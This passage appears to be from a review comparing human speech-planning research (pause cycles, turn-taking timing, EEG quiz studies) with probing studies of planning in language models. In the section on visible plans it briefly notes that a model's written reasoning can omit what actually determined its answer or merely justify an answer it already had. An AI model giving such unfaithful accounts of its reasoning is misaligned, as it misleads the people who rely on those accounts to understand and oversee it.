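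The time saved was only about 1 or 2 percent, and trials with a repeated object were no faster overall, so some of the saving may reflect which trials were compared. When a speaker had the certain word ready early, she would probably both start sooner and say that word first. The word order shows more convincingly that people can prepare part of an utterance while the rest of the message is still open, and that this can affect how they arrange what they say.

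That adds another influence to the ordering principles Levelt found in descriptions of dot patterns. "The vest and the pear" means the same in either order, so speakers can begin with whichever item they are sure of. The passer-by giving directions has less freedom, because a visitor needs to hear about the church before the bridge. The passer-by can't easily start with the bridge, even if it is the only part of the route she is sure of.

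### One sentence about one picture

Nearly all of these experiments ask for a single sentence or phrase about something on a screen. The experimenter sets the goal, and most of the content comes from the picture. In the size-contrast experiments, speakers decided for themselves whether to mention size, which Brown-Schmidt and Konopka rightly regard as an advantage over tasks that fix the whole message. But that decision concerns one adjective, and the tasks require almost none of the macroplanning that the passer-by needs to give directions.

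*Timing in Conversation* (2023) points out that laboratory speakers usually have to produce well-formed sentences of a set kind, while people in ordinary conversation can choose what to say and how much of it to prepare. They can open with an easy word such as "Well" and work out the rest as they go, but this leads to hesitations later.

Eye-tracking would be difficult to use on the passer-by's directions, because the method relies on speakers being able to see what they describe. She may glance at the church when she decides to mention it, but the bridge and the museum are out of sight, so her eye movements show little about when she thinks of them.

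## Pauses, reply timing and brain recordings in human speech

We might learn more about the passer-by's planning from her silences than from her eye movements. Psycholinguists have looked for signs of planning in the pauses people make when they talk at length, and in the short gap between a question and its answer. Replies are also well suited to brain recordings, because an experimenter can control when the listener knows enough to answer.

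### Hesitant and fluent phases

In 1966, Henderson, Goldman-Eisler and Skarbek described how speakers in a long stretch of talk alternate between hesitant phases, which are mostly silence, and fluent phases, which are mostly speech. They found the phases by drawing a line that moves right during speech and up during pauses. If a speaker produces 2 seconds of speech broken up by 4 seconds of pauses, the line climbs steeply, with a slope of 4 ÷ 2 = 2. If she then talks for 10 seconds with only 1 second of pauses, the slope drops to 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1. The steep part and the flat part together make one cycle.

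In some recordings, the more a speaker paused in a hesitant phase, the more they said in the fluent phase that followed. Henderson and colleagues called such speech rhythmic and concluded that speakers use the hesitant phase to plan the fluent one. Hesitant phases also contained more "ahs" and "ums", and their pauses were less likely to fall at grammatical boundaries, where a pause would help the listener.

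If the cycles come from planning, a new one should tend to start when the speaker moves to a new idea. Butterworth (1975), in *Hesitation and Semantic Planning in Speech*, tested this with recordings of eight men. Each man chose the propositions he most agreed and most disagreed with from a set on social and political topics, then argued in favour of both. Twenty uninterrupted stretches of their talk contained at least three complete cycles. Cycles lasted 18 seconds on average and ranged from 10.6 to 39.2 seconds.

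Butterworth chose three rhythmic stretches by different speakers. They contained 43 cycles, about one for every 40 words. The passer-by's 30-word directions to the museum would fit into a single cycle. For each stretch, eight students read a transcript and marked where one idea ended and the next began. Butterworth let them decide what an idea was, and they disagreed widely. One student divided the shortest text, of 201 words, into five ideas, and another made 24 divisions. He therefore counted only the boundaries that more than half of the students had marked. Seventeen of the 43 cycles began at one of these boundaries.

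By his calculation, the odds of so many matches arising by chance were below 1 in 100 for the shortest text and below 1 in 1,000 for the other two. But this calculation assumes that an idea or a cycle could begin between any two words, and both tend to begin at the start of a sentence. The longest text had 884 words, 21 cycles and 16 idea boundaries. If both could fall anywhere, one would expect 16 × 21 ÷ 884 matches, or about 0.4, and there were 8. However, 13 of the idea boundaries coincided with one of the text's 26 sentence boundaries, and 11 of those 26 were also the start of a cycle. Even if ideas and cycles had nothing else in common, the 13 should produce about

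13 × 11 ÷ 26 = 5.5 matches.

Eight is still more than that, but it is much less remarkable.

The students also read transcripts with ordinary punctuation. Whoever added the full stops had presumably heard the pauses in the recording, so the pauses may have influenced where the students saw a new idea. A transcript without punctuation would have been a better test.

### Random pauses

Jaffe, Breskin and Gerstman objected in 1972 that a random process could generate the same cycles. A hundred coin tosses, for example, will include runs of heads and runs of tails, so a graph of the running total of heads will have steep and flat parts. Henderson and colleagues estimated by eye where the slope changed. Butterworth checked this with independent judges, who largely agreed with one another, but people would probably also agree about where a random line bends.

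Such bends are more likely because pauses vary widely in length. Kirsner, Dunn and Hird (2005), in *Language Production*, measured 1,813 pauses in a woman's nearly 22-minute account of her life. Half were no longer than 42 milliseconds, but the longest lasted 14.7 seconds. On the graph, that pause alone would look like a hesitant phase, whatever its cause.

A link between pausing and later speech can also easily appear by chance in a short recording. Three cycles give only three pairs of numbers to compare, and unrelated numbers will show a positive relationship about half the time. Ten of Butterworth's 20 stretches counted as rhythmic, but he doesn't state how strong the relationship had to be, so it is hard to tell whether 10 is more than one would expect by chance.

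Butterworth wrote that his results "decisively" refuted the claim that the cycles are random. They are evidence against pauses being scattered without regard to content. But if a speaker tended to pause between sentences, for lengths of time that varied at random, her pauses would still match the boundaries between ideas better than chance, because ideas start where sentences start. The recalculated figures allow for a modest additional connection between cycles and ideas, but they come from three men whose speech Butterworth selected because it was rhythmic.

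He also suggested that the cycles might come from a biological rhythm, a kind of "cognitive stride" that planning uses but doesn't create. If so, a speaker's cycles should be about the same length in every kind of task. Later recordings of teachers and students had cycles averaging 22 seconds, with a standard deviation of 16 seconds, which is a lot of variation for a biological clock.

### What makes a pause longer

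If speakers use a pause to prepare what comes next, longer pauses should precede longer stretches of speech. Kirsner and colleagues expected to find this in a student's 20-minute account of their life, but found no relationship across about 1,800 pairs of a pause and the speech after it. They conclude that the result does not support the idea that cognitive work determines the length of pauses.

This dataset is large, but it comes from one speaker and tests a slightly different claim. Henderson and colleagues related all the pausing in a hesitant phase to all the speech in the next fluent phase. Someone who plans 15 seconds of talk might spread the work over four pauses, and then no single pause would predict the length of the speech right after it. Testing the older claim would require adding up the same data by phase. Length is also a crude measure of how much there is to plan. "Cross the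 bridge" is short, but the passer-by may need a while to decide that the bridge is the best way across.

Kirsner and colleagues propose that many influences multiply to set the length of a pause. In their illustration, breathing, the speaker's intention, message planning, memory, the state of the conversation, word search, grammar and sounds each get a value from 1 to 5, such as

3 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 1 × 2 = 2,400.

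The proposal multiplies the influences on a pause, and the total has no unit. If the value for message planning rises from 2 to 4, the pause doubles, but it also doubles if the value for memory rises from 2 to 4, so the length of a single pause can't show which influence was responsible for it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent influences tends to follow a bell curve. The logarithms of longer pauses roughly follow such a curve, but other processes can produce the same curve, so this is only weak support for the proposal.

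Some influences on pause length have little to do with planning. All 12 politicians studied by Kirsner and colleagues made longer pauses in speeches than in interviews, by nearly 300 milliseconds on average. Politicians usually prepare speeches in advance, so a speech should need less planning than an answer to a journalist. They probably lengthen their pauses for the audience. Students also paused longer when they described sad events than when they described happy or frustrating ones.

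People with Korsakoff's amnesia, a memory disorder associated with long-term alcoholism, made unusually long pauses when explaining routine tasks such as changing a tyre or making a sandwich. This fits the idea that speakers spend some of their pauses retrieving content, although the disorder may also slow speech in other ways.

### Describing a familiar route

Levelt finds the evidence for cycles suggestive and connects it to his own theory. In his reading, a speaker's attention shifts slowly between macroplanning, which gets most of it in the hesitant phases, and microplanning, which gets most of it in the fluent ones. He adds that these shifts will be audible only when macroplanning takes effort. Someone who already knows what to say may show no cycles, so their absence wouldn't mean that the speaker had no plan.

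In one experiment he cites, which is close to the situation outside the station, people described a route they knew well, from home to work, and one they knew less well. Silence took up 33 percent of the time for the familiar route and 37 percent for the other, a difference of just over one second in a 30-second description. When they described the familiar route again, silence fell to 27 percent, and fewer of the pauses came in the middle of a clause.

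Repetition had the larger effect, but it is harder to interpret because the speakers had just used the same words and sentences as well as the same landmarks. The two routes make a clearer comparison because both descriptions presumably needed much the same vocabulary, such as "left", "right" and "as far as". The extra silence for the less familiar route therefore probably came from working out the way. This effect is small, perhaps because speakers worked out much of the route while talking.

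Beattie (1979), in *Planning units in spontaneous speech*, used hesitations and gaze direction to study how much speakers plan at a time. He found signs of planning in units larger than a sentence and also in single clauses, but the clause-by-clause planning appeared only in the hesitant phases. This roughly fits the view that speakers work out an idea in the hesitant phase and then mostly carry it out. In later work, he asked people to put sentences from transcripts back in their original order. They did better with neighbouring sentences from the same cycle than with neighbouring sentences from different cycles.

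The reordering result shows that the content of a cycle tends to hold together, but the listener's needs could explain this as well as the speaker's planning can, since a considerate speaker pauses before changing the subject. The pause studies make it likely that people do some of their planning in units longer than a sentence, and that they do more of it in hesitant phases than in fluent ones. However, pauses reveal almost nothing about what a speaker has decided. A four-second silence before "Cross the bridge" would look the same whether the passer-by had used it to plan the rest of the route, to choose between two bridges, or to remember the word "bridge".

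### Two-tenths of a second

The case for early planning is stronger in conversation, where people reply very quickly. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the typical gap between speakers' turns at about 200 milliseconds. Across ten languages, the average gap before an answer to a yes-or-no question ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 468 milliseconds in Danish.

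Speaking takes much longer to prepare than that. In experiments where people name a picture, they need about 600 milliseconds to start saying a single word. Roughly 175 go to recognising the picture and choosing the concept, 75 to finding the word, and 350 to preparing its sounds. If a one-word answer begins 200 milliseconds after a question ends, the work on it must have begun

600 − 200 = 400 milliseconds

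before the end of the question. Longer utterances need a larger head start.

| What the speaker prepares | Time before speech begins | Head start needed for a 200 ms gap |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 600 ms | 400 ms |
| Two nouns | 740 to 800 ms | 540 to 600 ms |
| Three words | 900 ms | 700 ms |
| A simple sentence about a picture | about 1,500 ms | 1,300 ms |

Finding the first word and preparing its sounds together take 425 milliseconds. With a gap of 200 milliseconds, the speaker must therefore have chosen at least the first concept by 225 milliseconds before the other person stopped talking. Levinson and Torreira think that conversation may speed up some of these steps, but that the work on sounds, which takes most of the time, probably can't go much faster.

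The last row of the table shows that the argument has limits. In the American telephone calls that Levinson and Torreira analysed, stretches of speech between pauses lasted 1,680 milliseconds on average, but half were shorter than 1,227 milliseconds. To answer such a short turn with a full sentence after 200 milliseconds, a listener would have to start planning before the other person had said anything, which people can't routinely do.

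Speakers can reply quickly by beginning a sentence before its details are ready, as in the picture experiments, or by opening with a word such as "Well". Part of the 1,500 milliseconds is also spent looking at a picture, which someone answering a question doesn't have to do. And many turns in conversation hardly need a message. Levinson and Torreira found a "yeah", an "uh huh" or a similar short response in 73 percent of the 200 cases of overlapping speech they examined. An average over all turns mixes these short responses with real answers. Longer answers take longer to start, and questions with words such as "what" or "where" get slower answers than yes-or-no questions.

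### Waiting for silence

Critics have argued that many speakers may simply react when the other person stops. In three collections of conversations, between 41 and 45 percent of the changes of speaker came after gaps of more than 200 milliseconds, which the critics considered long enough for a reaction. Levinson and Torreira reply that 200 milliseconds is too short. Consonants such as "t" can contain up to 180 milliseconds of silence, so a listener needs about 200 just to recognise that the speaker has stopped. Choosing between two answers that are already prepared takes another 350, and the total is

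200 + 350 = 550 milliseconds.

In the same collections, between 70 and 82 percent of speaker changes came within 500 milliseconds, so a reaction to silence can explain only a minority of them. More importantly, the 350 milliseconds apply to prepared answers. Even someone who waits for silence must already have something ready to say to reply that quickly.

Speakers also have a social reason to hurry. Gaps of about 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, and listeners know this. In one recorded telephone call, a man asked whether the other person would be in the office on Monday, then answered "Probably not" himself after two seconds of silence. A slow reply can mean that the speaker is still planning, or that she has decided what to say and doesn't like it.

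Children's timing is further evidence that producing language takes up much of the time before a reply. Before infants can talk, they exchange sounds with their parents, and the gaps between turns shrink to around 800 milliseconds. Once they begin to use words, the gaps grow to nearly a second and a half, and they are still about a second at age five. The children already knew how to take turns, so the extra delay presumably comes from having to put together something to say.

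### A breath before a long answer

The gaps show that speakers start planning early, but they don't show how much of the reply the plan covers. Breathing offers a clue. People often give short answers with the air left in their lungs, while longer ones tend to need a new breath. When answerers do breathe in, they typically start about 15 milliseconds after the question ends. The decision to inhale takes between 140 and 320 milliseconds to reach the muscles, so they must have made it between

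15 − 140 = −125 and 15 − 320 = −305 milliseconds,

or roughly an eighth to a third of a second before the end of the question. Levinson and Torreira infer that people settle whether they need a breath while they are still planning the content.

This is the closest thing in the human evidence to an early estimate of a reply's length, but it is very rough. A breath distinguishes "Yes" from a longer answer, but not three sentences from six. The passer-by might also breathe in because she expects to speak, without knowing for how long.

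Listeners who breathe in before answering can also start planning later. The breath typically lasts more than 500 milliseconds, so the answer begins at least 515 milliseconds after the question ends, rather than 200. If a sentence takes 1,500 milliseconds to prepare, the listener then has to start up to 985 milliseconds before the question ends instead of 1,300, which is still well before the end. The very short gaps must come mostly from answers that people can give without a new breath.

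### Knowing what kind of answer to give

To plan a reply before the question is over, a listener has to work out early what the other person wants. *Timing in Conversation* gives the example of a tourist who asks, "Do you know how to get to the train station?" The tourist wants directions rather than just "Yes, I do," and the listener can start thinking about the route once she recognises the request.

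Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp and can show, to within a few milliseconds, when the brain's responses to two situations begin to differ. In one experiment that Levinson and Torreira describe, people heard the sentence "I have a credit card" after different remarks. It could answer "How are you going to pay?", turn down an offer to lend money, or offer help to someone who had no money. Although the words were identical, the EEG differed between these uses early in the sentence, often within the first 400 milliseconds. Listeners evidently expected a particular kind of action before hearing the whole sentence.

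In another experiment, people heard turns from real conversations and pressed a button when they thought each one was about to end. When a turn's last words were easy to guess, the EEG showed signs of preparation roughly halfway through, about 1,200 milliseconds before the end. The result shows that listeners can foresee the end of a turn early enough to plan a reply, but because they were preparing to press a button, it doesn't show that they do plan one.

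Listeners also seem to wait for a final signal before they respond. The last syllable of "So you're a student?" is longer and higher than the same syllable in "So you're a student at Radboud University?" When researchers moved the ending of the short question into the long one, people asked to press a button at the end of the question often pressed too soon, at "student". They pressed about 400 milliseconds after the end of a question that lacked such an ending, compared with about 100 milliseconds when it was present. Levinson and Torreira therefore propose that people prepare a reply as early as they can and hold it back until they hear the turn ending. The timing of a reply would then depend more on the other person's voice than on when the plan was ready.

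### The quiz about 007

Bögels and colleagues tried to detect the planning itself. In their quiz experiment, which Levinson and Torreira summarise, people sat in a shielded room and answered questions from a quizmaster they couldn't see. Some of what they heard was live and some was recorded, so the researchers could control the questions while the participants believed they were in a real exchange.

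Each question came in two versions, with the decisive clue either early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") or at the end ("Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?"). The two versions have the same answer and nearly all the same words, so any difference in timing must come from the position of the clue.

Within 500 milliseconds of the answer becoming available, the EEG showed a pattern associated with speech production in both kinds of question. In the early version, the pattern could appear a second or more before the quizmaster finished. To check whether it came from understanding the clue, the researchers ran a second experiment in which people heard the same questions but only had to remember them. These listeners presumably thought of James Bond too, without preparing to say his name. After comparing the recordings, the researchers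 attributed the pattern to planning an answer.

The comparison isn't perfect, because memorising a question is itself a task and may change how people listen. The quiz also rewarded early planning more than most conversations do, because the participants knew that they would have to answer every question and that each had one correct answer. Still, the quiz is much better evidence about timing than the gaps between turns, because it links the start of planning to a particular word. The gaps show only that planning must begin before the question ends.

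A different kind of experiment suggests that the demanding part of planning starts later. People did a second task while they listened to someone and prepared to speak, and their performance suffered most about half a second before the other person finished. However, they had to describe something on a screen that had no connection to what they were hearing, so they had less reason to start early.

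Levinson and Torreira think both early and late processes are involved. A speaker might find the answer as soon as she has the clue and work out its sounds later, which would fit both results. Listening and planning use many of the same parts of the brain, so they are harder to do together, and people may switch rapidly between the two. Recordings of conversation offer some support for this. When one person talks faster, the other tends to reply more slowly, perhaps because there was less time to plan during the question.

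### From when to what

The quiz recordings show that planning occurs and roughly when it starts, but not what the person is planning to say. The EEG pattern at the start of planning would presumably look much the same whether the answer was "James Bond" or "Sherlock Holmes". None of the three EEG experiments decodes even a single word of an upcoming reply.

The quiz would also be a poor test of whether a planned answer can be decoded from brain recordings, because the question determines the answer, as the prompt often does in studies of language models. A question with many good answers would be a better test. For example, several people could give directions to the same museum, with some mentioning a church and others a bank. If a decoder could tell the two groups apart before anyone spoke, it would be using information that isn't in the question. It would have to rely on a signal that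 these experiments have so far used to time the start of a one-name answer.

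## Where the model findings and the human findings match and differ

Psycholinguists know a fair amount about when people prepare a reply, but much less about what they have prepared. This is nearly reversed for language models, where a probe can often predict a topic or an answer from one hidden state but can't show whether or when that topic or answer became fixed.

| Point | Measured in people | Measured in models | Comparable? |
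|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Almost nothing, because the experimenter sets it | Almost nothing, because the prompt sets it | No |
| Selection of content | Looks at objects that affect a description | Animals, topics and events decoded from hidden states | Partly |
| Order of content | Order of finished descriptions, pauses between ideas | Decoded outlines, topics before and after a paragraph break | Partly |
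| Length | A breath before a longer answer | Number of tokens predicted from hidden states | Hardly |
| Commitment to an answer | When preparation begins | Which answer a probe predicts, and what can change it | Hardly |
| Revision on the way | Late additions, hesitations and repairs | Changes in a probe's estimate | Partly |
| Ability to report the plan | Mostly everyday experience | Models' predictions of their own replies | Not yet |

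### Goal, content and order

Outside the laboratory, a speaker's goal can take more than one reply to achieve. *The Architecture of Normal Spoken Language Use* describes an exchange in which two people take five turns to establish which newspaper one of them means. The speaker's goal stays the same, but she can't know at the start how many replies it will take. A probe that predicts features of a single reply would not detect a goal like this, even if a model had one.

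A better test would separate the goal from the wording. "It is cold in here" can be a request to close the window or a remark about the weather, and "Could you close the window?" makes the same request in entirely different words. Finding that a model's states were similar before the two requests but different before the remark would be some evidence that it represented a goal. The EEG experiment with "I have a credit card" also separated goal from wording, but it recorded listeners, not speakers.

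People and models both seem to settle the gist before the details, though the model findings don't establish that order. Konopka's speakers apparently took in who was doing what to whom before they worked out details such as "with sleeves". When Pochinkov and colleagues decoded upcoming paragraphs with their trained map, they usually found the subject but almost never the details. However, a broad topic is easier to decode than an exact date, whether or not the model settled it earlier. To establish the order, researchers would have to show that changing the gist early also changes the details, but changing a detail does not change the gist.

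The evidence about order is stronger for people. Levelt's speakers followed a few simple principles when they described dot patterns, whereas attempts to decode a model's outline mostly failed. A researcher could give a model the same task by describing the patterns in words, then check whether its description also begins with the simplest branch. This would compare the order of people's and models' descriptions, but not how far ahead that order is set.

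Models and speakers also both appear to prepare new content at boundaries. Pochinkov and colleagues could recover the next topic much better at the paragraph break than just before it, and Butterworth's speakers began new cycles of hesitation where one idea gave way to another, somewhat more often than chance would predict. The match may not be real, since the copying method is bad at finding a new topic mid-sentence and speakers tend to pause between sentences whether or not the idea changes. Even if it is real, only the speaker gets extra time at a boundary. The passer-by can stay silent for four seconds before she mentions the bridge, while a model puts a paragraph break through the same layers as the word "the". The break may still be a convenient place for the model to gather information.

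### Length

Length is one of the easiest properties to decode from a model's hidden states, but Levelt's account of macroplanning has no variable for it. In his account, a speaker chooses what to convey, and the number of words depends on how many points she makes and how she phrases them. Length has a small effect much later in speech production, when prepared words are held in a short-term store and each additional unit adds about 10 milliseconds to the time needed to retrieve one. Because the sounds of those words are already prepared by then, this effect doesn't show whether speakers plan the length of a whole reply.

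Models can also treat length as a target. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes asking a model for sentences of a given length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Almost all the sentences had exactly the right length when the target was below 11 words, and the median error was under 4 words when the target was 24. A person would probably have to draft the sentence and count the words.

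The difference may be smaller than it looks when nobody asks for a particular length. A probe may only be predicting length from the number of steps in a route, and someone who knew the passer-by's route could predict the length of her answer in the same way. Researchers disagree about how to describe such results. In their LARFT study of length requests, Zhang and colleagues interpret a decodable length at the first token as a global strategy, while Merzouk and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from similar evidence.

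### Commitment, revision and self-report

People and models can both revise an early plan. Cox and colleagues could predict models' yes-or-no answers about anachronisms almost perfectly before any reasoning, but a misleading rationale then reversed more than half of them. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka's speakers added "small" to a phrase they had already begun, which is a smaller change because it adds a detail rather than reversing the answer. The quiz about 007 is a closer comparison because "James Bond" is the whole answer, but it shows when people began to prepare that answer, not how firmly they had settled on it.

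Forced answering would work on people too. A researcher could interrupt someone who is reasoning aloud, ask for her answer at once, and compare it with her final answer. As with models, the interruption might itself make her choose an answer.

Speakers and left-to-right models can't take back a word, so they can only add a correction. In spontaneous speech, people hesitate or correct themselves about once every 20 words. Models rarely do so in ordinary replies. Merzouk and colleagues collected replies to grade-school maths problems from two models. The word "wait" never appeared in the 1,313 test replies from Llama-3.1-8B, and it appeared only three times in those from Qwen3-32B.

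The causes of revision differ as well. Speakers in the size-contrast experiments revised after noticing a second triangle on the screen. A model writing a reply gets no new information from outside, but it has to continue from whichever token the software draws. The jump in the length probe's estimate at "Wait" may be a response to that draw, in which case it isn't much like a speaker's response to the second triangle. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a "Wait" without a rise in the estimate would be a sign of decorative reasoning. People do something similar when they say "let me think" although they already know the answer.

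When speakers report a plan, they have more access to their ideas than to their wording. *The Architecture of Normal Spoken Language Use* puts fluent speech at two to three words per second, which is too fast for speakers to think about each word. Dong and colleagues found that models estimated the length of their own responses far less accurately than a probe did. People might also do badly on this test, since length isn't part of a speaker's plan in Levelt's theory, but none of the human experiments described so far included it. It would be fairer to ask both people and models for the gist. For example, the passer-by and the model could name the landmarks they are about to mention, and their replies could then be checked against those lists.

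### What probes and timing can detect

Merzouk and colleagues trained one set of probes on replies to 7,473 maths problems. If those replies averaged about 227 tokens, as Llama's did on the test problems, the training data contained roughly

7,473 × 227 ≈ 1.7 million hidden states,

each with a known number of tokens remaining. Konopka's analysis, which is large for a study of speakers, used 1,885 sentences from 51 people.

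The bigger difference is in how researchers analyze the data. With a probe, they can search thousands of numbers for any pattern that predicts the outcome, which makes probes good for finding content. Psycholinguists have to decide beforehand what a look or a pause means and then test whether its timing fits, so timing is good for detecting effort.

When Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the correct response lengths among the hidden states, their probe's average error rose from 34.5 tokens to about 67, close to the 70 from always guessing the same length. The hidden states therefore did contain information about length, whereas researchers mostly have to infer that people have planned content in mind at all.

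Timing methods don't transfer to models either. A harder message can delay a speaker, but a model makes one pass through its layers for each token, whether it is about to write "Yes" or the opening of a long story. The closest equivalent to thinking time is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes, which rose with difficulty in the study by Sheng and colleagues. Comparing a speaker's pauses with that number would make more sense than comparing them with a probe's accuracy.

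One test in *What's the Plan?* would work on both models and people. The researchers took the second line of a rhyming couplet that a model had written, removed its last word, and had the model complete the line again without seeing the first line. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance, so the earlier words must have led towards it. Researchers could do the same with the passer-by's directions by removing the end and having other people complete them. The result would show how strongly the earlier words lead towards the ending, but not when the person or model chose it.

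### Guessing a person's reply from the question

A predictor given only the prompt's length and wording improved on a constant guess by half as much as the length probe did. None of the human studies described so far has a comparable baseline, even though listeners can often guess what sort of reply is coming. For example, a listener would expect "Is the museum open on Mondays?" to get a shorter answer than "How do I get there?"

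Suppose researchers want to know whether a breath reveals the length of an answer. They record replies to a mixture of questions, and a constant guess misses by 12 words on average. A predictor that knows only whether the speaker breathed in misses by 9, which looks like a modest sign of planning. But listeners who hear only the questions miss by 8, and adding the breath to their guesses reduces the error to 7. The breath then contributes

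8 − 7 = 1 word

beyond the question, not the 12 − 9 = 3 words it seemed to. Most of what it revealed was that the speaker had heard a question that needs a long answer.

The baseline should be stronger than a word count. For people, it should be another person who knows the town and hears the same question, and for a model, it should be a second model of similar ability given the same prompt.

Asking everyone the same question would remove the problem, as Jung and colleagues did when they gave their models a single story prompt. But talkative people may also breathe more deeply, so the depth of a breath could predict the length of an answer even if the speaker hadn't planned it. To rule this out, researchers would need several answers to the same question from each person, who would remember the first answer when giving the second.

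### Studies that connect the two

*What's the Plan?* cites experiments on how people plan their words, including work by Brown-Schmidt and Konopka, and suggests that similar mechanisms could plausibly exist in language models. It uses these studies as a source of ideas but tests only models, so it doesn't compare human and model results.

Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, come closer to a human version of a probing study. They examined whether the words a speaker has not yet said affect the word she is saying. In "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail", the beginning hardly suggests "send", but "through the mail" makes it much more likely. Their measure is

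log *p*(word | words before and after) − log *p*(word | words before)

Suppose "send" has a probability of 0.01 given only the words before it and 0.2 given the words on both sides. With natural logarithms, its score is log(0.2 ÷ 0.01) = 3.0. In "I went to the post office to send packages through the mail", the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.8, for a score of 0.47, because "send" is already likely from the beginning of the sentence. Subtracting the log probabilities removes what can be predicted from the earlier text, which the comparisons for decoded paragraphs did not do.

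To estimate the probabilities, they trained a small GPT-2 model on recorded conversations and taught it to fill in missing words. The study uses the model only as a measuring instrument and doesn't test whether GPT-2 plans. They then analysed 435,795 words from fluent stretches of telephone conversations. People say predictable words faster, and predictability from the following words had a larger effect than predictability from the preceding ones. A simpler measure that treats the preceding and following words separately predicted word durations better, but using both measures worked better than using either alone.

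This is good evidence that speech reflects something about upcoming words. Whether it reflects a plan is less clear, because the measure is symmetrical. The speaker may have said "send" quickly because "through the mail" was ready, or saying "send" may have made the rest easier to prepare. Upadhye and Futrell accept both readings. They also cite recent work suggesting that very local context may be enough to explain such effects, so the horizon could be as short as a word or two.

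In their second study, Upadhye and Futrell looked at 773 slips that speakers corrected, such as "military" changed to "government". Words were more likely to occur as slips if they fitted the preceding text, and less likely if they fitted the following text. In this example, "military" scored 0.25 for fit with the following text and "government" scored 0.86. They suggest that speakers make such slips when their plans for the rest of the sentence don't sufficiently constrain the current word. But the speaker said the rest of the sentence after correcting herself, so it would naturally suit "government" better. The result doesn't establish that she had planned it when she said "military".

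Another comparison uses reading times. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, fitted a straight line to GPT-2's hidden states at three successive words and measured how far the next state fell from it. In data from 181 people reading stories, words whose states fell farther from the line took longer to read, even when the words were not surprising. The effect was small, about 0.8 percent, compared with 4 percent for surprising words whose states stayed close to the line.

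Barenholtz proposes that text keeps moving in one direction for a few words at a time because people plan a few words, say them and plan again. The study can't confirm this explanation because it measured readers, not speakers. If the explanation is right, human planning leaves traces in text, and a model trained on that text could reproduce them without planning. A likeness between a model's states and a speaker's plan would then not be enough to show that the model plans.

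### Plans in visible text

Many models now write out their reasoning, and some write an outline, before they reply. *What's the Plan?* calls planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output and implicit when it exists only in hidden activations. For explicit plans, a person writing an essay is a better comparison than a passer-by.

Linda Flower and John Hayes based their influential account of writing, *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981), on recordings of people who thought aloud as they composed. In their account, planning consists of generating ideas, organising them and setting goals. Writers switch between planning, turning ideas into text and reviewing the results throughout the process, and they may change their goals because of something they have just written. A plan can be a sentence, a single key word or an image.

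A model's outline can cover the parts of macroplanning that are hardest to find in hidden states. Before answering the museum question, a model might write that the visitor is on foot and doesn't know the town, that the church is easier to spot than the bank, and that the bridge should come before the museum. This outline contains a goal, a choice between alternatives and an order. Researchers can also test it without a probe by replacing "church" with "bank" and checking whether the directions change. Scalena and colleagues similarly altered the numbers in a model's reasoning and found that the effect on the answer depended heavily on whether the model was already confident.

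Written plans are imperfect evidence too. People who think aloud don't report everything, and talking may change how they write. A model's written reasoning can also omit whatever determined its answer, or justify an answer it already had. The model produces an outline one token at a time as well, so the outline can't show whether a plan in the hidden states or something else made it begin with the visitor rather than the bridge.

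A writer can delete her opening sentence after finding a better ending, whereas a left-to-right model can't delete a token it has already written. The model can, however, draft an answer in its reasoning and write a different one in its reply. DiffusionGemma revises many positions at once, so it is closer to a writer editing a draft.

### Functional or superficial

A model's early states would be functionally similar to a speaker's plan if they did the same job, whatever they were made of. They would have to contain information about later content, and that information would have to affect the words before it. The best evidence for this is the question-answering experiment in *What's the Plan?*, where steering at the question mark changed both the noun and the article before it.

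Speakers and models also face similar demands. Both have to produce coherent language in order, without taking anything back, and Pochinkov and colleagues argue that staying on topic requires some representation of upcoming content. Cox and colleagues add that it would be wasteful for a model to derive again a conclusion it has already reached. Settling on an answer early avoids that repeated work, both for a model and for a person in a hurry. Human planning is also partial and often rough, so a model doesn't need a complete outline to resemble it.

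Those who call the likeness between model and human planning superficial can point out that the decoded information rarely affects what the model writes. Ma and Rui call a state "planning-compatible" if a probe can decode a later word from it, and most of their models met only this standard at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that even large models seldom plan far ahead when they complete couplets.

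*What's the Plan?* quotes the objection that a system which takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own", and notes that it applies to implicit planning too. The paper replies that models could still use simpler, heuristic forms of planning. A model also computes at every token of the prompt and can reuse the results, so it does more than one token's worth of computation before it answers. But the objection does identify a real difference, because the passer-by can spend longer on a difficult route before she says "Go", whereas a model that replies directly can't.

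The theories of speaking also include a stage that nobody has shown in these models, in which the message exists without words. A model's middle layers may represent content fairly abstractly, but the same state also has to help predict the next word, so finding abstract content there would not establish a separate stage before wording. In people, too, the message is inferred, and no experiment described here has recorded one directly. However, the bilingual speakers noticed a size contrast at different times in English and Spanish, which gives some reason to think that content and wording can be separate.

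How much the missing stage matters depends on what counts as a plan. A model can plan without that stage if a plan is any early state that helps cause later words, and the question-answering experiment already provides an example spanning a few words. But if a plan must be a message in Levelt's sense, even a successful patching experiment on a whole reply would not show a goal, alternatives, or a message separate from the words.
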